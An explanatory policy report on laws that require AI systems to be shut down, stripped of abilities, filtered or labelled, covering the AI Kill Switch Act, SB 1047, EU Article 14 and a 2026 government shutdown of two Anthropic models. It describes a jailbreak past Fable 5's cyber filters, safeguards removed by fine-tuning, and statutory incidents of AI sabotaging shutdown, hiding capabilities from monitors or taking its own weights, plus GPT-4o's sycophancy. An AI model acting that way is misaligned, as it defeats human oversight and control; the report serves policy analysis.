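# Laws that assume AI capabilities can be switched off

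## What the laws ask for and how an AI model can be controlled

Several laws and bills on artificial intelligence (AI) require that someone be able to shut an AI system down, remove an ability or a piece of information from it, block certain outputs, or attach a lasting label to what it produces. All of these duties require some control over the AI model, the trained program at the core of the system. How much control exists, and who has it, depends largely on where the model runs. Two OpenAI releases illustrate the difference.

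In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company completed the update on Friday 25 April and could see by Sunday that the behaviour was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took around 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. Stopping a model is faster than replacing it, because a provider can refuse every request at its own servers within minutes.

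In August of the same year OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download. It runs on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller gpt-oss-20b runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 with GPT-oss*. OpenAI has no access to those machines, and its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that attackers could retrain the released models and that the company would then be unable to add safeguards or "to revoke access". *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares the two cases and reports more than 3 million downloads of gpt-oss-120b a month.

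GPT-4o was a hosted model, meaning it ran on computers its provider controlled and users reached it over a network. gpt-oss-120b is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its weights, the numbers that determine what it does, and run or change it. There are also arrangements in between. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, lists seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models published with their training data and code. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) places the critical boundary at the public release of the weights. Before that, a developer can still update filters, monitor use, cut off customers or shut the whole system down.

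### How a model comes to have an ability

A model of this kind is a very long calculation, arranged in layers of simple units called neurons. Numbers called weights set how strongly one unit affects another. Software sets the weights during training, rather than programmers writing them by hand. The software feeds the model a passage of text, has it predict the next word or word fragment, and measures the error. It then works out whether a slightly higher or lower value of each weight would have made the error smaller, and adjusts the weight slightly in that direction. In symbols, each weight w becomes w − η × (slope of the error with respect to w), where η is a small step size. The first and largest stage of training, called pre-training, repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or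 hundreds of thousands of chips.

Pre-training gives a model broad knowledge but no consistent way of answering. Developers give it one through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset to change behaviour. OpenAI first trains the model on example answers written by people or other models. It then has the model write its own replies, scores them, and adjusts the weights to make replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers also use this stage for refusal training, which teaches a model to decline certain requests but leaves the underlying ability in the weights. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune them again to produce a derivative model, a changed copy that may behave quite differently from the original.

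Running a finished model is called inference. The software turns the user's request into numbers, passes them through the layers, calculates a probability for every possible next word fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Ordinary inference does not change the weights. It needs nothing from the developer, so a copied file works as well on anyone else's computer as on the company's, and stopping inference in one place does not stop a copy elsewhere.

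Training adjusts all of a model's weights together, so an ability does not end up in a separate part that someone could switch off. Anthropic (2025), the company that develops the Claude models, describes a model's outputs as the product of transformations distributed across many units. Harmful and harmless abilities also overlap. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that legitimate science and dangerous work use the same reaction equations, genetic sequence notation and low-level computer commands, so a model comes to represent them in much the same way. An edit aimed at one is liable to damage the other.

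Attempts to remove specific abilities from models support this to differing degrees. *SCALPEL* (2026) describes an effort to remove 24 separate language abilities from a small model with about a billion weights. Translation was only partly removed, with accuracy falling from 82.5% to 57.5%, but the model's general ability held up. Removing "language generation" went worse, raising the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from about 11 to about 51. The paper attributes this to broad abilities depending on circuitry that many tasks share.

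Something closer to a switch exists for one behaviour, complying with harmful requests. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) searched for the weights that support it. They multiplied each weight by the slope of the model's error on a harmful answer to estimate how the error would change if that weight were zero, and they spared the weights that mattered most for ordinary tasks. Setting roughly 0.0005% to 0.001% of all weights to zero sharply reduced harmful answers, even under several jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards), and most general test scores barely changed. But the altered models kept the underlying knowledge. They could still explain why a request was dangerous, and fine-tuning on a few harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers. The team could not isolate factual knowledge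 with the same method.

Researchers disagree about how cleanly the inside of a model divides into separate parts. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that people can now understand most individual neurons, contrary to a long-standing view that networks pack unrelated concepts together. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) counted how many neurons 23 open models must keep for each word fragment if their predictions are to stay nearly unchanged. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. The largest of Google's Gemma 3 models needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. These findings are compatible. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, even though the neurons involved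 generally represent related concepts. Being able to read where a fact is stored would help someone who had to remove it, but would not ensure that they could do so without affecting other knowledge.

Researchers have also tried to plan for removal while training a model, by steering chosen knowledge into a set of weights that the developer can later delete. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested this on models with 64 million and 254 million weights, far fewer than leading systems have.

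### Where someone can intervene

If there are few ways to remove one capability from inside a model without affecting others, most practical control has to come from the stages around the model. There are six places to act, and releasing the weights changes who can act at nearly all of them.

| Point of control | What someone can do there | Who holds it for a hosted model | Who holds it after the weights are public |
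|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Leave material out so that the model never learns it | The developer | The developer for the original; anyone can teach the material to a copy |
| Weights | Retrain or edit the model | The developer; customers only through a service it runs | Anyone with a copy |
| Filters around the model | Check requests and answers, and block some | The provider | Whoever runs the copy |
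| User access | Check identities, close accounts, end the service | The provider | Download sites, for new downloads only |
| Computing hardware | Withdraw computing power or switch machines off | The provider and its cloud company | The owner of each machine |
| Finished output | Label it, detect it, take it down | The provider at first, then users and online platforms | Users and online platforms |

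Developers' first chance to control a model is when they choose its training data. Casper and colleagues note that developers find it hard to remove something once a model has learned it. For that reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) ranks data filtering, which means leaving chosen material out of the training set, as currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release.

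A filter here means a separate program that inspects a model's inputs or outputs. It is useful on a provider's own servers, where users have no access to it. A developer can publish a filter with an open-weight model, but anyone who downloads both can run the model without the filter. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore advises developers to focus on measures that take effect before release or that travel with the weights. Safety training travels with the weights, but its value depends on whether it survives later fine-tuning.

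Access is the control that people most easily overestimate, because a developer can remove a release from its own page while copies remain elsewhere. Microsoft published a speech generator, VibeVoice-TTS, on 25 August 2025. It removed the code eleven days later, after finding that people had used the tool in ways that did not fit its stated purpose, according to the project page, Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025). AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice*, a public mirror, restores the missing code from a copy kept by a community of users, under the permissive licence that Microsoft had attached. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, removal from the main download sites deters casual users, but a determined person can still find a stored or reposted copy.

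Control over hardware is strong where the hardware is large and few companies own it, but it does little to control a model that can run on a desktop computer. A provider that hosts a model keeps control of it only as long as nobody steals the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025, but warned that data centres might not withstand the best-resourced attackers.

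Providers lose control of the finished output soonest. A provider can put a watermark (a hidden pattern that software can recognise) into a picture, or attach provenance metadata (a record of how the file was made and with what tool). After that, whoever saves, crops or reposts the picture controls what happens to it.

### What the laws demand

The legal demands fall into four kinds: stop the system, remove something from it, block certain outputs, and label the output.

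The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. Congress, is a current example of a demand to stop. Representative Ted Lieu introduced it as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026, according to the congressional record. It would require large AI companies to keep the technical means to stop inference, cut off users' access and shut a system down. The bill defines those companies as ones that offer their technology through a "programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism", so it is aimed at hosted models.

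A removal demand covers what the model contains, such as a person's details, a protected text or a dangerous skill. The developer can try unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge or an ability from a finished model, or can train a new model on different data. A blocking demand is narrower, because the model may keep the knowledge as long as the system does not give the forbidden answer. A provider can try to meet this demand with refusal training and filters. A labelling demand restricts neither the knowledge nor the answer, and requires only that other people can tell where the output came from.

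Drafters do not always make clear which of these they want. The Kill Switch bill would have officials consider measures short of shutdown, including "disabling or restricting a capability". A provider could do that by switching off a tool such as web browsing, filtering a topic, or trying to train the ability out of the weights. Training out an ability is harder than changing a tool's settings because a model's abilities are entangled in its weights.

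How strict a duty is matters as much as what it covers. A result duty requires someone to bring about or prevent an outcome. An invented example is "A provider shall ensure that its model never gives instructions for making a nerve agent." One successful jailbreak breaches that rule, however careful the provider was. An effort duty requires reasonable or state-of-the-art steps, as in "A provider shall take reasonable measures to keep its model from giving instructions for making a nerve agent." A court would then examine the provider's conduct, and a single bad answer would be evidence of a breach but not proof. A feasibility clause limits a duty to what can be done, as in "A provider shall, to the extent technically feasible, prevent its model from giving instructions for making a nerve agent." The parties would then argue about what was possible at the time and who has to prove it.

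Actual legal texts mix these forms. The Kill Switch bill makes the ability to stop inference a result that a company must achieve. But it requires a company under a shutdown order to notify users only "to the extent practicable", and it counts good-faith efforts among the factors that set the size of a fine.

Three questions help in judging any duty of this sort, and the first is who can carry it out. A statute may name a developer, a provider or a platform, but the party it names may not be the one that controls the model. The original developer has control while it handles every request itself, but may have none over a copy that someone else has fine-tuned and put on another server.

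A test also has to specify the attacker, because a safeguard that works against ordinary users may fail against someone who rewords a request, crops an image or retrains the model. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI had its staff act as attackers and use the company's own training software to fine-tune the model for biological, chemical and cyber harm. Its internal safety group concluded that even then the model did not reach OpenAI's "High" capability level. This is good evidence about the methods OpenAI tried, but weaker evidence about later methods.

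It is harder to verify that a company has removed an ability from a model than that it has shut down a server. The Kill Switch bill would have the Secretary of Homeland Security use audits, remote data or on-site inspections to check that a company had obeyed an order. An inspector can see that a server has stopped responding, but testers can check that an ability is gone only by trying and failing to elicit it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that failing to find a risk does not show that the risk is low, particularly when the testers had little access or time.

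## Laws and bills that require a way to shut AI down

A US federal bill, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and the European Union's AI Act all require some way to stop an AI system. They differ on who must be able to stop it and which copies the requirement covers. Developers cannot stop copies that other people hold, and California's legislators rewrote their definition of a shutdown so that the bill would not require developers to do so.

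### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, is sponsoring the AI Kill Switch Act with a Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran of Texas. At the end of November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted to pass it before the current Congress ended. If it doesn't pass by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

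The text before the U.S. Congress would work through regulations. Within 90 days of enactment, and again every year, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to issue rules through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The rules would require each covered company to keep the technical means to do four things:

- stop inference, so that the model produces no more output;
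- end users' access to it;
- suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that the company or the Secretary considers a risk, either of a serious incident or of a breach of the law or the terms of service;
- shut the technology down.

The text does not explain how shutting down differs from stopping inference, and it sets no time limit for either. A provider can do all of these on its own servers. Suspending a pattern of use is probably the hardest, because the provider must first recognise the pattern across many accounts.

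Officials would also have to consider requiring milder measures for use when there is evidence of a credible risk, though they could leave any of them out of the final rules. These measures include slowing the model down, restricting access or computing power, suspending the system, and moving whatever depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. Another is "disabling or restricting a capability", which a company could do for a software tool but not dependably for knowledge held in the model's weights.

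The bill covers a company only if it meets three conditions. It must operate a covered technology, or a system that incorporates one. It must offer that technology to others through a hosted service, a programmatic interface (a connection that lets other software use the model) or something similar. And it must have earned at least $500 million in revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates' revenue, so a very large company with a small AI business would not qualify. A technology is covered only if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices.

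Nikki Bhargava, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, similarly expects the bill to apply to the leading developers and the first companies that build systems on their models, but not to ordinary businesses that use a product that includes ChatGPT (TechTarget, *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*).

A developer that only publishes weights seems to fall outside the definition. It does not operate the copies that other people download, a download is not much like a hosted service, and the developer may earn nothing. A cloud company that ran the same weights for paying customers could qualify if it earned enough. Rep. Ted Lieu has also described the problem in terms of hosted systems. In an interview reproduced in his office's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), he said the bill was urgent because of what "advanced closed-weight models" were already doing.

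Later rules could change this. The Secretary would have to update the definitions of "covered entity" and "covered technology" within 90 days and then annually, considering, among other factors, how companies make model weights available. The bill does not specify whether open release should count for or against coverage. If officials extended the four requirements to developers that only publish weights, those developers could not meet them.

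A company that hosts a model and also publishes its weights would have to be able to stop inference "of a covered technology of such covered entity", and that phrase does not limit the duty to copies the company runs. Officials or a court would probably read in that limit, since the company could not stop copies run by others, but a few more words would have made it explicit.

### When the government could order a shutdown

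The Secretary could issue an emergency order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- the system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- it conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
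- it enters a "loss-of-control scenario", which means that it pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

A loss-of-control scenario requires no injury or damage. The text gives serious examples, such as a system that changes its own safety restrictions or gains access to its own weights without permission, but the general definition is broad enough to cover much ordinary misbehaviour.

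The definition is narrow in that it excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", meaning tests in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. The two events that the sponsors cite fit this definition poorly. The break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face began inside an OpenAI evaluation and involved an unreleased model, as Broadband Breakfast points out. The government issued its June 2026 order against two Anthropic models because of weak safeguards, which are not a covered incident until something goes wrong.

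Before issuing an order, the Secretary would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order could require any of the four actions or another step, as long as it was proportionate to the incident. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and its operating records, so a shutdown under this bill would not delete the model. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. The Secretary would then have five days to decide, and the request would be treated as refused if there was no decision by then. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

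Fines would be up to $2 million a day for an ordinary violation and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. At the higher rate, a company that just met the revenue threshold could owe a full year's qualifying revenue after 25 days.

One clause weakens the duty by treating a violation caused by a "technical defect" as if it had not happened, provided the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose shutdown mechanism failed during an emergency could argue that it owed nothing because it repaired the mechanism in that time. The bill does not require companies to rehearse a shutdown, which would be the most likely way to find such a defect early. CISA would publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down, but their deadline is 90 days after the deadline for the binding rules.

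### California's SB 1047

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act*, in February 2024. The original text defined a "full shutdown" as ending a model's operation, "including all copies and derivative models", on every computer in the custody, control or possession of "a person". Derivative models included modified copies, unmodified copies, and combinations of the model with other software.

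The definition did not specify which person it meant. If it meant the developer, the duty covered the developer's own machines. If it meant anyone who held a copy, no developer that had published its weights could comply. The developer needed this shutdown capability before training began, and the duty lasted until the developer could reasonably rule out that the model had a hazardous capability.

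Supporters of open-source models objected that only the developer of a closed model could guarantee a full shutdown, according to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*. Amendments in June 2024 replaced "a person" with the developer of the original model or the operator of a computing cluster. They also exempted models obtained under a licence available to anyone without negotiation, such as an open-source licence. The blogger thezvi argued in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that the bill had always meant this, but added that nobody can shut down a model once its weights are public, so the exemption removed the duty where the danger remained.

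Later that month, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) assured open-source users that the models they download "will not contain an immutable kill switch". For derivatives, the committee's version limited the shutdown duty to those "controlled by a developer". The final version, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), applied the same limit to the original model. A full shutdown now meant stopping all covered models and derivatives that the developer controlled, as well as the training of a covered model.

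SB 1047 required the developer to be able to shut the model down "promptly" and to describe in advance the conditions under which it would do so. The bill did not prescribe a method. The unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* states that developers did not have to shut down open-weight copies outside their control.

The final text of California's SB 1047 covered some systems that the federal Kill Switch Act leaves out. It applied to training as well as use, even before a developer had offered the model to anyone. A company that kept a sufficiently large model for its own staff would therefore have needed a way to shut it down, which the federal bill would not require.

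#### Who answers for a changed copy

Limiting the shutdown duty did not settle who was responsible for a model that someone else had fine-tuned, and the drafters tried several cut-offs. Under the early June 2024 version, a copy stopped being a derivative, and became someone else's responsibility, once its fine-tuning used more than 25% of the computing power that went into the original. The committee replaced this with a fixed amount, 3 × 10^25 calculations, which is 30% of the 10^26 that brought a model under the bill. In August Wiener added a minimum cost, and Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains that anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning would have no duties as a developer.

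The committee doubted that the original developer could guarantee the safety of every copy below such a threshold, writing that "it is not clear that this is possible." It compared GPT-4's training data, about 13 trillion tokens (word fragments) according to leaked specifications, with the 50 to 100 examples that OpenAI had said were enough for fine-tuning to begin changing a model's behaviour. The committee put those examples at roughly 200,000 tokens, which makes the training data about 65 million times larger. The leaked figure may be wrong, but even a large error would leave a very large gap. The computing power used to modify a copy is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to whether the copy still has its safeguards.

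The final clause on fine-tuned copies was also awkwardly written. It could be read to cover only copies that cost more than $10 million to fine-tune, which would exclude the cheap modifications that most worried the committee.

For copies that a developer could not recall, the final bill relied on duties that applied before release. The developer had to take reasonable care to build safeguards against "critical harm" (on the scale of mass casualties or $500 million in damage) from the original model or its derivatives. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model. A company that planned to publish weights could meet these requirements, because they applied while it still held the only copies.

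Enforcement also became milder. The June version let the state attorney general ask a court to order a full shutdown or the deletion of a model and its weights. By August the bill no longer named either remedy, according to Calvin, although a court could still have issued an injunction under the ordinary rules.

#### The veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Governor Gavin Newsom (2024) gave two main reasons for rejecting the bill. He argued that it could give the public a "false sense of security" because it selected models by size and cost, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it did not consider whether a system was making critical decisions, handling sensitive data or being used in a high-risk setting.

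Newsom did not mention the shutdown duty, so his veto is not evidence that the duty was unworkable. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) described the duty as covering models that companies "directly control". Newsom's complaint about thresholds also applies to the Kill Switch Act, which uses the same $100 million figure for computing costs and adds a revenue test.

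### Europe's stop function and other proposals in Congress

The European Union gives the power to stop an AI system to the people who supervise that system. *Article 14* of the AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, those people must be able to, among other things, override the system's output and interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

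For example, if an employer uses AI to sort job applications, which the Act treats as a high-risk use, its staff need a way to halt that system. Halting it doesn't affect anyone else's system. Who trained the model and whether its weights are public make little difference, because an employer that runs a downloaded copy can stop that copy. The duty therefore avoids the problem that troubled California's drafters, but it also does much less, since stopping one system leaves every other copy of a dangerous model running.

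The difficult part of Article 14 is making sure the system stops in a safe state. Stopping the recruitment system does little harm, since it only leaves some applications unsorted. But a system that controls heavy machinery may be mid-movement when someone presses the stop button, so its designer has to decide beforehand what the machine will do next.

The EU has postponed this duty to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Makers of products that use high-risk AI as a safety component have until 2 August 2028, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

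Three other proposals in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, would let the government block a dangerous model. None had become law by 4 December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the three. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

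Refusing to approve a release does not require an off switch, and it can work for open-weight models as well as hosted ones, as long as the decision comes before anyone downloads the weights. Limits on growth are also more practical than removing an ability afterwards, because a developer can apply them before it finishes training a model.

The FRONTIER Act could also affect whether a state can pass a bill like SB 1047. According to Broadband Breakfast, the version introduced by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That list does not include a shutdown duty, but SB 1047 also contained audit and reporting duties. In November, Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would leave more protective state laws in place.

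| Text | What it assumes | Main qualifier | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | A company that hosts a model can stop it, cut off users and suspend patterns of use | Covers only hosted access with at least $500 million in revenue; allows 30 days to correct a technical defect | In a House committee |
| SB 1047, February 2024 version | "A person" can stop every copy and derivative in that person's possession or control | The duty ends once the developer can reasonably exclude a hazardous capability | Amended in June and August 2024 |
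| SB 1047, final version | A developer can stop training and the copies it controls | No shutdown duty for copies outside the developer's control | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The people overseeing a system can halt it safely | High-risk systems only | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts | The government can identify and block a dangerous model | Blocking a release works only before the weights are public | Not law |

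### Whether a required switch creates a new weakness

The sponsors mainly argue that developers have no legal duty to maintain a working way to intervene. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) also cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported such a requirement. In an opinion article, Lieu adds that the government had to improvise in June with an export-control order, a trade instrument that left it no option between doing nothing and taking the models offline.

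This is a stronger argument for clear legal powers than for new technology, since providers of hosted services can already stop them. But that general ability may not be enough for every customer. Bhargava reports that some businesses already ask AI vendors for shutdown controls in their contracts, because they cannot unplug a computer that belongs to someone else. Bhargava also warns that the controls in the bill would be costly to build and that existing systems do not necessarily have them. This warning is more plausible for finer controls, such as suspending a pattern of use, than for stopping a service altogether.

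The most developed objection comes from CyberScoop's opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, which argues that a required kill switch is a backdoor, a deliberate weakness that attackers will try to exploit. It cites as a precedent the Clipper Chip, which the U.S. National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt communications while guaranteeing the government access to them. A year later, researchers found a flaw that let unauthorised people exploit the access mechanism. The article acknowledges that Clipper threatened the secrecy of messages, whereas a kill switch threatens the availability of a service.

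A larger difference is who would operate the mechanism. Clipper gave the government its own way into other people's communications, whereas under the Kill Switch Act the Secretary would send an order and the company's own staff would carry it out. The Act would not give any official a control to operate or require companies to put anything in software on their customers' machines. It also would not introduce the basic ability to interrupt a hosted model. OpenAI already had enough control over its servers to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, and an intruder who gained the same access could do damage without any new law.

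The objection is more persuasive if the rules lead companies to build new, centralised controls. A single command that stopped every hosted copy of a model would be more useful to an attacker than separate controls in different data centres, and a convincing forged government order might be enough to trigger it. The bill does not specify who inside a company may use the shutdown mechanism or how the company must protect it.

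Critics also worry about people who depend on the systems. *Flicking the Kill Switch on California's AI Leadership*, a criticism of SB 1047 by the industry group NetChoice, claimed that nobody would develop open-source AI because competitors could shut down their work, but the final bill gave competitors no such power. NetChoice also complained, more plausibly, that a business may hesitate to build a product on a model that could disappear. The CyberScoop article extends this concern to banks, power grids and foreign governments that buy American AI.

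The Kill Switch Act only partly addresses this risk. Officials would have to consider possible disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, but the section on emergency orders requires only that an order be proportionate to the incident. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider the effect on infrastructure each time they carried out a full shutdown.

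## What a shutdown order can stop

On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals, so it turned both models off for everyone that evening. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June. It had no kill-switch law to rely on and had used export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the government had never before used those rules to control access to an AI model.

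### The jailbreak and the order

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, Anthropic said at their launch. The model is unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Anthropic offered Mythos 5, with few restrictions on that ability, to a small group of organisations that defend important software. It released Fable 5 to the public with filters meant to redirect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5's weights still contained the hacking ability, and Anthropic relied mainly on the filters to keep the public from using it. Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden uses, although the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one.

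Within days, researchers at Amazon found a narrower way past the filters. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon is among Anthropic's largest investors and also sells access to its models. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic about the problem, and that on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described it to White House officials and then to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

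Accounts differ on how much warning Anthropic received. An administration official told Axios that officials spent hours early on 12 June trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and users had lost access by about 10 p.m. The shutdown took less than five hours from the written order, or about nine from the call.

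In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain a licence before providing either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person", wherever they were. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in News Times. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign staff.

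### Whether the order was justified

The two sides disagree about how dangerous the jailbreak was. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that he also said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Anthropic's statement of 12 June described the technique as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said the demonstration it had reviewed found only minor, known vulnerabilities. It did not mention the exploit code until its account of 30 June.

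By then Anthropic had tried the same tasks on other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested on the exploit, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, reached a similar view after reading Amazon's report. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask, and that the government's response seemed out of proportion to the findings.

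The government has given less evidence for its position. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary responsible for export controls, later told a House committee that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that assessing models was the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) but did not describe its findings. Anthropic reports that CAISI has since tested both the original safeguards and their replacements and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That assessment is hard to reconcile with an order that treated the original safeguards as inadequate.

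Still, the officials had reasons to act quickly. A credible company had reported that its researchers got past the safeguards on a model, and Anthropic considered the unrestricted version of that model too dangerous for the public. The officials could not determine in an afternoon how far the technique extended. Unlike a suspension, a successful cyberattack often cannot be reversed. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that there would have been no order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or paused access.

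Some of the officials' concerns predated the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. By then, Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to those receiving its Mythos technology, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. These concerns may explain why the order covered Mythos 5. Anthropic had already lifted Mythos 5's cybersecurity filters for approved users, so a way around Fable 5's filters was no new reason to restrict Mythos 5.

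The main argument against the order is that it probably kept little from attackers. If weaker models can do the same work, someone who loses Fable 5 can use one of them. Anthropic also argued that every model on the market has narrow jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to its competitors would stop nearly all new releases. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) proposes matching the response to the danger. A narrow jailbreak might call for a fix and closer monitoring, while the government would reserve emergency orders for acute threats.

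The legal basis was also doubtful. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Someone who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer but does not receive the weights. Lutnick also relied on a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but applied it to foreign nationals from every country. No court has decided the question, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that the legal backing was "novel and uncertain".

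On the public evidence, the jailbreak did not justify withdrawing both models worldwide. Briefly pausing Fable 5 while CAISI checked Amazon's report would have been easier to defend. The government's evaluation might support a stronger response, but outsiders cannot judge that without seeing it.

### What changed before access returned

The government restored access in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to more than 100 American institutions, including their foreign employees, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Four days later he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became publicly available again on 1 July.

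Lutnick's letter of 30 June listed three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that the letter set no criteria for doing so and gave Anthropic no right to a hearing or an appeal. Spencer Fane, a law firm, represented a customer suing over the order.

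The main technical change was a new filter that Anthropic trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks that technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. That success rate is only weak evidence that the filter would block techniques nobody has reported yet. Anthropic did not claim to have removed the underlying ability from the model, and Mythos 5 users wanted that ability back to find weaknesses in their own software.

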